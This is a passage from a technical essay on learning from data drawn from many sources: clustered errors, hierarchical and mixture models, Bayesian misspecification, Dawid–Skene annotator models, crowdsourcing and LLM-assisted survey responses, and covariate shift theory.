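where rᵢⱼ is the residual of reading j at station i and n is the total number of readings. For the stations this gives the correct 0.10 °C. It assumes that the sources are independent of one another and that there are many of them. "Many" can be a demanding condition: R-bloggers' *More Sandwiches, Anyone?* (2018) quotes a developer of small-sample corrections, who warns that the regular formula can do poorly even with 100 clusters. It works well in this example because every station supplies the same number of readings. Imbens and Kolesar recommend a small-sample correction as a matter of routine.

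### Source-level effects

The alternative is to put the sources into the model. A hierarchical model has separate parameters for each source and a distribution that links them. For the stations it is

yᵢⱼ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, with bᵢ ~ N(0, τ²) and eᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σ²).

Here θ is the city's temperature, bᵢ is the offset of station i and eᵢⱼ is the noise in one reading. This gives the correct standard error for θ and an estimate of every offset. With m readings per station, the estimated offset is roughly

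m/(m + σ²/τ²) · (station average − overall average).

If σ = τ, a station with one reading 3 °C above the overall average gets an estimated offset of 1.5 °C, because half the gap is probably noise. With 100 readings, it gets 99% of the gap. Estimates for sources with little data therefore rely more on data from the others, which is useful when most sources supply only a few points. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) similarly report that analysing many data sets jointly gives a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each one separately.

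Andrew Gelman writes in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017) that he has no use for robust standard errors because he would model clustering and unequal variances directly. Evaluators of AI systems also model clustering directly. In *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, each participant tried every system several times and each expert rated every system several times, so the developers used hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating their certainty.

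The model also assumes that the offsets come from one distribution, average zero and are unrelated to each other. If all the stations contain the same sensor and it reads 0.5 °C too high, the estimate of θ is also 0.5 °C too high, and the standard errors don't reflect this. Because the model assumes that the offsets are normally distributed, a single station stuck at 120 °C raises the estimate of τ from 1 to about 10 °C, and the model then hardly corrects the noisy averages of stations with few readings.

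### Mixtures

A normal distribution of slopes centred on 0 has the wrong shape for the diners, because it makes 0 the most likely slope and no diner has a slope of 0. Suppose ratings also have noise with standard deviation 1, and a new diner gives one rating, y = 1 at x = 1. A hierarchical model with normally distributed slopes of standard deviation 1 estimates this diner's slope at 0.5. A mixture model, in which each source belongs to one of k groups, gives an 88% chance that the diner likes spice.

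Learning the groups from data is much harder than using them. Jain, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches*, point out that with one point per source the general problem is NP-hard even for two groups, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Most earlier methods avoided this by assuming that

- every group is large,
- every group follows a linear relation,
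- the groups' slopes are well separated, and
- inputs follow the same symmetric normal distribution in every group.

The last assumption would require fans of horror films and fans of musicals to rate the same mix of films.

Jain and colleagues drop all four, but they need at least two points from each source and somewhat more from a few. Two points help because a source's slope affects both of them. In the diners' case, the product xy averages 0 over all ratings. If we multiply xy for one rating by xy for another rating from the same diner, the result averages 1, since the two minus signs cancel. We can therefore use pairs to detect that slopes differ from 0 even though the pooled slope doesn't. Jain and colleagues use such small batches to find the few directions in which groups differ. They then use larger batches to collect similar sources and estimate each group's slopes by gradient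 descent, with clipping to limit the influence of other groups.

The method can recover any sufficiently common group that follows a linear relation, even if other groups do not. It still assumes that the sources in a group are nearly alike and that noise is independent of the input. It outputs a list of candidate rules, and choosing among them for a new source requires a few labelled points from that source, so there is no way to choose a rule for a user with no history.

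### Bayesian methods with a wrong model class

Bayesian methods keep a whole distribution over the model class. They multiply a prior by the likelihood of the data and rescale the result into a posterior. If the class does not contain the true distribution p, the posterior should concentrate on the member closest to p in KL divergence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that it can fail to do so at realistic sample sizes.

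In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest experiment, a coin toss determines how each point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is noise around 0. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The model class contains polynomials up to degree 50 with the same noise level everywhere, so it includes the correct curve, y = 0, and is wrong only about the noise. Yet with 100 points the posterior favoured complicated curves that predicted badly. The points at (0, 0) lie on the correct curve, but standard Bayes did very well without them.

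This happens because averaging curves that agree at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with x, which no single curve in the class can do. The average then predicts the distribution of y better than the best single curve, but its central prediction is worse. In larger experiments with four relevant inputs, raising the number of candidate inputs from 50 to 100 did no harm when the noise assumption was right, but the method needed far more data to recover when the assumption was wrong.

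Their repair raises the likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^λ.

With λ = 1 this is standard Bayes, and with λ = 0 the data have no effect. For each candidate λ, their SafeBayes method goes through the data in order and scores how well parameters drawn from the posterior given the earlier points predict the next one. It then picks the λ with the best total score, which was about 0.4 in the polynomial example. SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

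Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that the effect in real data needs further study. Their method also assumes independent points, and it estimates the same closest member as before, so the diners' slope stays at 0. For the stations, λ ≈ 0.02 would give the right standard error, since 10,000 readings would then count as about 200. But λ is a single exponent that rescales the uncertainty about every parameter equally, while dependence within sources affects some parameters far more than others. Szpiro and his co-authors instead derived a Bayesian regression whose uncertainty estimates are as robust as the sandwich formula's and have the same limits.

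### What large neural networks change

Most of the examples so far use single numbers, straight lines or polynomials, whereas a large neural network can approximate almost any function. Misspecification still matters for such a network, but largely not in the shape of the prediction rule. A network trained on y = x² can learn the curve itself, so its answer doesn't depend on which straight line fits best, at least where there are data.

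For the diners, however, the best possible prediction from x alone under squared loss is the average of y at that x, which is 0 everywhere. Even a network with a trillion parameters can do no better, because x does not identify the diner. It can do better if its input also includes earlier ratings by the same diner, since it can then infer the group. This is a real advantage of large networks, but it depends on adding information about the source to the input, and it disappears for diners without a history.

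Dependence within sources can do more harm when the model is flexible. Suppose a network learns to predict readings from each station's coordinates, and the developer tests it on a random fifth of the 10,000 readings. The network can memorize all 100 station offsets, so its average squared error on the test readings is about 1.01. At a new station with an unrelated offset, no rule can average below 2. The network's test error is therefore about half its error at new stations. A constant prediction of 20 °C would score about 2 on both, so the random test would be accurate for it. The developer can avoid the problem by holding out whole stations, but only if they know which readings came from the same station.

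Theory for networks has to limit dependence between observations explicitly. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) studies over-parametrized networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data. One step of its proof replaces widely spaced observations with independent copies. The chance that any copy differs from the original is at most the number of observations times a measure of how much earlier data can change the probabilities for a later point. This bound is small if dependence fades with time, as it does for the weather, but a weather station's offset is the same ten years later, so the dependence it creates does not fade.

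A flexible model still depends on assumptions about noise. A network trained with squared loss on data that include the ten stuck stations learns 30 °C, the same value the average gives. Choosing an architecture or a penalty on large weights also means assuming something about the noise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with some wrong labels and built a symmetry of the task into the first layer. When the wrong labels respected the symmetry, larger networks generalized better. Random wrong labels broke the symmetry, and the networks could not fit them all and generalized erratically. A stronger penalty on large weights restored good performance under random wrong labels because the network then ignored most of them.

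Another form of this problem arises in neural posterior estimation, where scientists simulate data from many parameter values and train a network to output a distribution over the parameters given the data. Real data may look unlike any of the simulations. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), conventional sampling from the posterior then at least converges to the KL-closest parameter, which is wrong but interpretable, whereas the network's posterior may simply be inaccurate. Neural posterior estimation, though more flexible, can therefore lose the one guarantee that Huber and White provided.

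*Deep Neural Network Driven Simulation Based Inference Method for Pole Position Estimation* (2025) includes a small physics example in which the training noise is normal and the noise in the data is exponential. Training on matching noise would give more accurate results, but this requires knowing the noise distribution in advance. Kelly and colleagues group the available fixes into robust summaries of the data, generalized Bayesian updating, and extra parameters for the simulator's errors. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) extends generalized Bayesian updating, which includes the exponent λ, to neural posterior estimation.

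## From 1979: labels from many annotators of unknown reliability

A hierarchical model can estimate how far each weather station reads too high or too low. Many sources instead supply labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", which are either right or wrong, and often nobody has the correct labels to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in patient records, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently. They showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the correct answer for any patient.

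### The Dawid–Skene model

In the model, each item has one true label, which is c with probability p_c. Annotator w has a table of error rates,

e_w[k, c] = the probability that w answers k when the true label is c.

A doctor who misses a disease in 30% of the patients who have it, and reports it in 2% of those who don't, has the entries 0.30 and 0.02 in two different columns. The model also assumes that annotators make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. The chance that the true label is c and the annotators answer y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is then

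p_c · e₁[y₁, c] · e₂[y₂, c] · e₃[y₃, c] · …

Dawid and Skene knew neither the tables nor the labels, so they estimated each in turn from the other. They used this product to find the probability of each label from the current tables, then used those probabilities to fill in the tables again by counting.

1. Start by setting each item's label probabilities to its shares of the votes.
2. Fill in every annotator's table by counting. An item that is 70% likely to be spam counts as 0.7 of a spam item and 0.3 of a good one. Estimate p_c in the same way.
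3. Recompute each item's label probabilities from the product above, rescaled to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, in which no round can lower the likelihood of the observed answers. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Karger, Oh and Shah are less confident in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), because the result can depend heavily on the starting values.

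### Weighing the votes

Suppose three annotators sort pictures into "suitable for children" and "not suitable". Both labels are equally common, and the annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whichever label is true. A majority vote is right if at least two of them are, which has probability

0.9 · (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 · 0.6² = 0.79.

The vote is therefore worse than the first annotator alone. The best rule gives an annotator with accuracy a the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker annotators have a combined weight of 0.81, so they never overrule the first, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. At least six annotators of accuracy 0.6 would have to agree with each other to outweigh the first.

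The accuracies can be worked out from agreement alone. Let s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two independent annotators agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2, so doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product s₁s₂. The first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pictures, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and therefore

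s₁² = (0.16 · 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64.

This gives s₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The negative root, under which all three are wrong more often than right, fits the answers equally well. Ruling it out requires assuming that annotators are better than chance on average.

The calculation also needs a lot of data. With 100 pictures, the standard error of the smallest product is about 0.1, more than twice the product's value of 0.04, so the estimate of s₁ is nearly useless. With 10,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.01. Even with unlimited pictures, EM is slow in this example. Its first round estimates the accuracies as 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70, and it takes about eleven rounds to give the first annotator more weight than the other two combined.

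### Paid crowds

Dawid and Skene's model became much more widely used once strangers began to label data online for a few cents per task. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues trace part of this growth to a 2008 finding by Snow and others that pooled labels from non-experts could match expert quality on several language tasks.

How many labels does a buyer have to pool? Karger and colleagues answer this for yes-or-no tasks. Each worker has an unknown accuracy a, the same on every task, and the quality of the crowd is

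q = E[(2a − 1)²].

In the simplest crowd Karger and colleagues consider, a share q of the workers are "hammers", who are always right, and the rest are "spammers", who answer at random. They prove that reaching an error rate of δ takes on the order of (1/q) ln(1/δ) answers per task. For the worst crowd of a given quality, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Majority voting needs many more answers per task. Among ℓ answers, the hammers put the right answer ahead by about qℓ votes, while the spammers' random answers shift the count by about √ℓ in either direction. The majority is reliably right only if ℓ is well above 1/q². If 10% of workers are hammers (q = 0.1), that means hundreds of answers per task instead of tens.

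Their method assigns tasks to workers at random, then alternates between scoring workers and scoring answers, much like EM. When it uses a worker's answer on one task, it judges the worker only by their other tasks, so the answer can't count as evidence for itself. The method needs (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1, where r is the number of tasks per worker. With q = 0.1 and 11 answers per task, each worker has to do more than 11 tasks. Below that threshold, further rounds increased the error in their simulations, so the buyer did best to stop after the first, which is essentially a majority vote. Choosing tasks as answers come in doesn't lower the order of the cost, because workers come and go and a buyer can't return to the good ones.

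Real crowds include more than workers who are always right and workers who guess at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Justin Sulik, who expects 5–10% of online survey data to be junk, depending on the platform. It also describes work by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, who studied accounts with a record of bad data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Many researchers had thought these accounts were bots. When shown objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, and video interviews confirmed that they were real people. Litman also found social networks where people traded worker accounts and advice on getting into surveys.

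Some labelling errors end up in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used trained models to flag suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them.

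### Copied answers, hard items and check questions

The agreement calculation assumes that annotators make errors independently, and it fails badly when they don't. Suppose the second and third annotators in the example above share their answers, so that they always agree. Each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the first annotator on 58% of pictures. The products are now 0.16, 0.16 and 1, so the formula gives s₁ = 0.16 for the first annotator and s = 1 for the two who share answers.

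| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimate if all are independent | Estimate if the second and third share answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The model now estimates that the copiers never make mistakes and gives no weight to the best annotator. Its labels are right 60% of the time, no better than a majority vote, yet it assigns them complete certainty. Adding more pictures makes the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

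Items that are hard for everyone also create shared errors. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on nine tenths of the pictures, but on the remaining tenth they tend to fall for the same misleading detail and are right only 10% of the time. With many annotators, the vote is almost always right on the ordinary pictures and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so its error rate settles at 10%. Each annotator's true accuracy is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, but they agree with the consensus 90% of the time, so the model estimates their accuracy as 0.90. The basic Dawid–Skene model assumes that a worker's error rate does not depend on the particular task, and Karger and colleagues make the same assumption.

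Buyers often try to avoid these problems by mixing in check questions with known answers. An honest annotator with 90% accuracy gets about 18 of 20 right. A cheat who recognizes the check questions gets all 20 right and guesses on everything else. If the buyer estimates accuracy as (correct + 1)/(total + 2), which avoids infinite weights, the honest annotator's vote gets a weight of 1.8 and the cheat's gets 3.0. Check questions still catch annotators who are careless throughout, but they work much less well against anyone who can recognize them. They also don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translating a paragraph.

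### When most raters may be unreliable

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, allow unreliable raters to do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. There are n raters and n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The fraction of raters who are reliable is at least 1 − ε, which can be well below half. A manager, who can rate a few items personally, wants to find the best βn items.

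If reliable raters are a minority, the manager has to rate a few items too. Suppose 30% of raters are reliable, and another 30% rate the same way but with the items shuffled, so that they rate item 7 as the reliable raters rate item 12. The two groups are equally large and consistent, so the manager can't tell from the ratings alone which group to believe.

Their method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing and therefore forming one large group. If a fraction 1 − ε of raters are reliable, at most 1/(1 − ε) separate groups can be that large. With 30% reliable, there are at most three, and the manager can test each one against a few ratings they have made themselves. (Algorithms in the later theory of list-decodable learning likewise return a short list of candidates when most data may be bad.) Two raters will rarely have rated the same item, so the method can't compare them directly.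 Instead, it fills in the missing entries of the table of raters and items, looking for a completed table that fits the observed ratings and in which the raters follow only a few distinct patterns. It also lets each rater favour only a share β of the items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving half of all items the top score.

The main theorem says that, with probability at least 99%, the chosen items have an average quality within γ of the best possible selection if

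- each rater rates on the order of 1/(β(1 − ε)³γ⁴) items, and
- the manager rates on the order of ln(1/((1 − ε)βγ))/(βγ²) items.

Neither number grows with n, so the manager's work is the same for a thousand items as for a billion. But both numbers can be huge. With 30% of raters reliable, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the first expression is 3.7 million and the second is about 5,800, ignoring unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say the first is probably not the best possible, but the second is close to it. The theorem shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but it doesn't provide figures that a labelling project could use for planning.

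It also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and largely share the manager's ranking. Ratings with no single right answer are a different problem. A small trusted sample would still work very well for the three picture annotators. A manager who labelled 100 random pictures would find that the copiers were right on about 60 and the first annotator was right on about 90.

### Why deep networks tolerate some label noise

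There is good evidence that a network trained on enough examples averages out label errors by itself when the errors are random, so this effort may be unnecessary in such cases. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. The networks still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly.

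This is less surprising given that the right label is still the most common one. With ten digits, about 10 of the 100 random labels for an image are right by accident, so on average 11 of its 101 labels are right and each wrong digit has 10. The best rule for the noisy data is therefore the same as for clean data. The noise only makes the rule harder to find, and the network needs more examples to tell 11 from 10.

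Errors that depend on the input change the rule a network learns. Suppose annotators call every husky a wolf, and huskies make up 1% of the pictures. The most common label for a husky is then "wolf", so a network that learns the labels perfectly gets every husky wrong, however many examples it has. Replacing a random half of all labels with coin flips could do less lasting damage than mislabeling this 1%. If the same annotators also label the test data, the mistake won't show up in the network's score.

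Asking more annotators doesn't help with an error they share. If five annotators are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20% of the time. One therefore can't tell much about the damage from a figure such as "20% label noise" without also knowing where the errors fall and whether annotators share them.

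### Crowd answers written by language models

Annotators who have never met can make the same mistakes by using language models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. These participants made up 8% of the sample on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 84% on MTurk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and some people may have admitted it by clicking at random. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination.

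Other studies looked for AI agents, programs that fill in a whole survey by themselves. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) combined five tests, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 preprint that was funded by Prolific and used Prolific's own detector.

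| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| Preprint described by Retraction Watch | Answers flagged by Prolific's detector | under 1% (12 companies pooled) | about 16% |

These percentages measure different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that separate evidence is needed for people who get help from a model, agents that someone sends to a survey link, and agents that operate on a platform without human help. The distinction is sound, although two of these researchers have ties to Prolific and the detector behind the lowest figures is not available to outside researchers. In all three studies, MTurk was far worse than the alternatives. It stopped accepting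 new customers at the end of July 2026.

The low figures are only as reliable as the detection methods behind them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Zhang and colleagues' newer tests caught every commercial agent that worked without human help, while only 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that they never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost should deter people who take surveys to earn money, but it is much less likely to deter anyone who would pay to change the result.

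When few respondents are agents, many of the people flagged by even a good test are honest. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, the 6% flagged on Prolific would mean that about 3.7% of respondents were agents and nearly two in five of those flagged were human. With 200 respondents, the 6% is not reliably higher than the rate for the people tested in person.

Language model help with individual answers is harder to detect. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about their experience with crowdsourcing, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers had noticed text from language models. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from assisted ones in such data. Prevention had mixed results in Xu and Malkin's experiments. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8% to 0%, but with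 50 people in each group the drop could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

When votes are combined, it matters little whether a person or an agent enters the model's answer, because the answers resemble each other either way. Xu and Malkin measured how similar in meaning participants' answers to one open-ended question were. Similarity averaged 0.54 among suspected users of language models and 0.35 among the others. They also asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the remaining participants did.

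Such similarity can make a vote worse even if the model is better than the people it replaces. Suppose nine independent annotators are each right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 90% of the time. Now four of them start pasting answers from the same model, which is right 80% of the time. If the model is right, the vote needs only one of the five remaining people to agree. If it is wrong, all five have to be right. The accuracy of the vote is

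0.8 · (1 − 0.3⁵) + 0.2 · 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The combined label has become less accurate even though four annotators have improved. If a fifth joins them, the model's answer wins every vote and the accuracy is 80%. With only four, Dawid–Skene weights would lower the accuracy further, because the model's users always agree and would look infallible, like the two copiers. In practice people use different models and prompts, so their answers agree less often, but any errors they share still leave the buyer with fewer independent opinions than they paid for.

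A trusted sample can reveal some of this, provided that its labels don't come from the same model. On questions with five options, two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, and who choose among the wrong options at random, will give the same wrong answer on 1% of questions. Two people who paste answers from one model that is also right 80% of the time will give the same wrong answer on 20%. But hard questions often have one tempting wrong option that careful people choose too, so a buyer who removes everyone with shared mistakes will lose some honest annotators.

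## From 2000: test data that differ from the training data

A rule learned from perfectly labelled data can still predict poorly if it is later applied to different inputs. In the simplest form of this problem, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of output to input does not. This occurs when a spam filter's new users receive more newsletters than the old ones did, while everyone still agrees on what counts as spam. It also occurs in surveys when some groups answer more readily than others.

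Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed when the shift matters. If the model class contains the true relation, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is still the best choice in large samples. Otherwise, the fit settles on a member of the class that suits the training inputs, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

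The curve y = x² illustrates both cases. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of

∫₀¹ (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 1/180 ≈ 0.006.

For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has an error of

∫₁² (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 241/180 ≈ 1.34.

At x = 2 the fitted line predicts 1.83 instead of 4. The line y = 3x − 13/6 fits the new region well, with an error of only 1/180, but the training data provide no reason to choose it. A quadratic fit recovers x² exactly, so it has zero error on both intervals.

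When the outputs are noisy, the quadratic fit is no longer exact, and small errors in its coefficients cause prediction errors that grow outside the training range. For 10,000 training points between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the expected squared distances from the true curve are as follows.

| Fitted curve | Inputs from 0 to 1 | Inputs from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
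| Quadratic | 0.000003 | 0.00026 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0.000005 | 0.15 |

The quadratic and fourth-degree classes both contain the true function, so their errors shrink in proportion to 1/n despite the shift. But the fourth-degree fit needs about 600 times as much data as the quadratic fit to reach the same accuracy between 1 and 2. So in practice, a class that contains the true function only because it is very large protects much less against such a shift.

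*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends Shimodaira's result to finite samples. It proves that when the parametric class is correct, no method can beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. In linear regression with n training examples and d independent normal inputs of standard deviation 1, the error is of order (d + a²)/n, where a is the distance between the mean training input and the mean input in use. With 40 inputs, each shifted by half a standard deviation, a² is 10 and the error grows by only a quarter.

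They argue that such results are becoming more relevant because today's large models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. But their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, whereas many different settings of a large network's weights can fit the same training data and make different predictions on other data.

### Importance weighting

Shimodaira's remedy for a wrong model class is to multiply the loss at each training point by

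w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x),

the ratio of the input's density in use to its density in training. The weighted training loss then has the right expected value:

E_train[w(x)L] = ∫ p_train(x) · (p_test(x)/p_train(x)) · L dx = E_test[L].

Suppose 95% of the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other 5% are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and all inputs in use lie between 1 and 2. A straight line fitted without weights has an error of 0.51 in use. Importance weighting gives weight 0 to the large group and 20 to the small one, which brings the error back to about 0.006 but ignores 95% of the data. Ignoring them would have no benefit if the model were a quadratic, so Shimodaira recommends weighting only when the model class is wrong. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between equal weights and full importance weights, and he chooses them with an information criterion,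 an estimate of the expected loss.

If all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, weighting cannot help. Every training point then has weight 0, so every line has a weighted loss of 0 and we cannot use the loss to choose between them.

Even when the training data cover the new region, a few points can receive nearly all the weight. Weighting n points is roughly equivalent to having n/E_train[w²] unweighted ones. For a normal input with standard deviation 1 whose mean shifts by a, E_train[w²] equals exp(a²). With 10,000 training points, a shift of 1 leaves the equivalent of about 3,700 points, a shift of 2 leaves about 180, and a shift of 3 leaves about one. When the 40 inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, the equivalent of less than half a point is left, although the same shift reduces the accuracy of plain regression with a correct model by only a quarter. The guarantee that Ge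 and colleagues prove for weighting assumes that the weights have an upper limit, which these weights don't have.

Weighting whole sources is often more practical. If one country supplies 80% of the training data but has only half the users, its data get a weight of 0.625 and data from the other countries get 2.5. By the same approximation, this reduces the effective sample size by about a third. The method works if the people who supply data in each country resemble those who don't.

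Decentralized data can also shift in ways that weighting by inputs cannot correct. In the earlier example, half the diners liked spice and half disliked it. If the first group grows to 70%, the best pooled slope rises from 0 to 0.4, although no diner's taste has changed. The distribution of x hasn't changed either, so every weight is 1 and the fitted slope stays at 0. A change in the mix of sources can change the relation between x and y when x doesn't reveal the source. A drifting sensor changes the relation more directly, since the same temperature produces a different reading.

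### What unlabelled inputs can tell us

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow the relation of output to input to change as well. Their result is for rules that answer yes or no. For every rule h in the model class H,

R_test(h) ≤ R_train(h) + D + J.

R_train and R_test are a rule's error rates under the training distribution and the distribution in use. D measures the distance between the inputs of the two distributions. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of inputs in use, and D is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of rules. J, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule in H achieves.

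The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves J. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most D higher than on the training inputs, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding D to the error rates gives the bound.

One can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs in use. The harder the two sets are to tell apart, the smaller D is. A spam filter could estimate D for a new user from mail the user has never sorted.

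The numbers are discouraging, though. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound has to add

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

to hold with probability 1 − δ, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. For a linear rule with 100 adjustable weights and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.22 with a million messages from each side and 1.8 with 10,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee says nothing about a user with 10,000 messages. The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

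J is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can estimate it without labels from the distribution in use. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that a better algorithm can't avoid this problem. One of their examples can be restated as a street of 100 houses, where the task is to use a house's position along the street to predict whether its front gets sun at noon. The model class contains rules that classify houses as sunny up to some point along the street and shaded beyond it. All the training data come from the odd-numbered side, which is in the shade, but the rule will apply to the even-numbered side, which is in the sun.

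Covariate shift holds here, since no house changes its label. D is only 0.02, because odd and even houses alternate along the street. The class also contains a perfect rule for each side. But J is 1, and the rule that fits the training data, "every house is shaded", is wrong about every house it will be used on.

They prove that, without labels from the distribution in use, covariate shift and a small D do not guarantee success, and neither do covariate shift and a small J. Importance weighting doesn't solve this, because it can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another that looks identical in training.

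No house appears in both training and use, and hardly any photograph or email does either, so almost any labels would be consistent with covariate shift. That assumption is useful only when combined with another, such as that similar photographs have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those data can be unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, which are often easy to collect.

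Many methods train a network so that its internal features look alike for training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. This makes D small, but it can remove information needed for prediction. In the street example, a feature that ignores which side a house is on would look almost the same for both groups but be useless for predicting sunshine.

A few labels from the distribution in use help much more. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the errors on labelled data from the training distribution and from the distribution in use, with weight α on the latter. The mismatch then adds at most (1 − α)(D + J), but a large α makes the result depend heavily on a small sample. In their experiments on sentiment classification, an intermediate α did better than using either kind of data alone or weighting every point equally. In the street example, labels for even two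 or three sunny houses would expose the problem.

### Estimating the error from agreement

Without any such labels, a developer needs a different assumption even to estimate a rule's error. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that the input splits into three parts that are independent given the true label. The distribution in use can otherwise differ greatly from the training distribution. They build on Dawid and Skene's idea of estimating accuracy from agreement, using three parts of a model instead of three annotators.

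Suppose two labels are equally common and each of the three parts is equally accurate on both. If each part is right 90% of the time, any two agree on 82% of inputs. If agreement falls to 58% for new users, the developer can infer, without labelling any data, that each part is right only 70% of the time for them.

Steinhardt and Liang extend the calculation from right-or-wrong answers to losses that also depend on a model's confidence.

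1. For each unlabelled input, each part of the model gives a score to every possible label.
2. Average these scores, and the products of scores from two and from three different parts, over all inputs.
3. Solve for the frequency of each label and the average scores under it. This is possible because, for a fixed label, the average of a product equals the product of the averages.
4. Match the recovered groups to label names in the way that gives the lowest loss, and report that loss.

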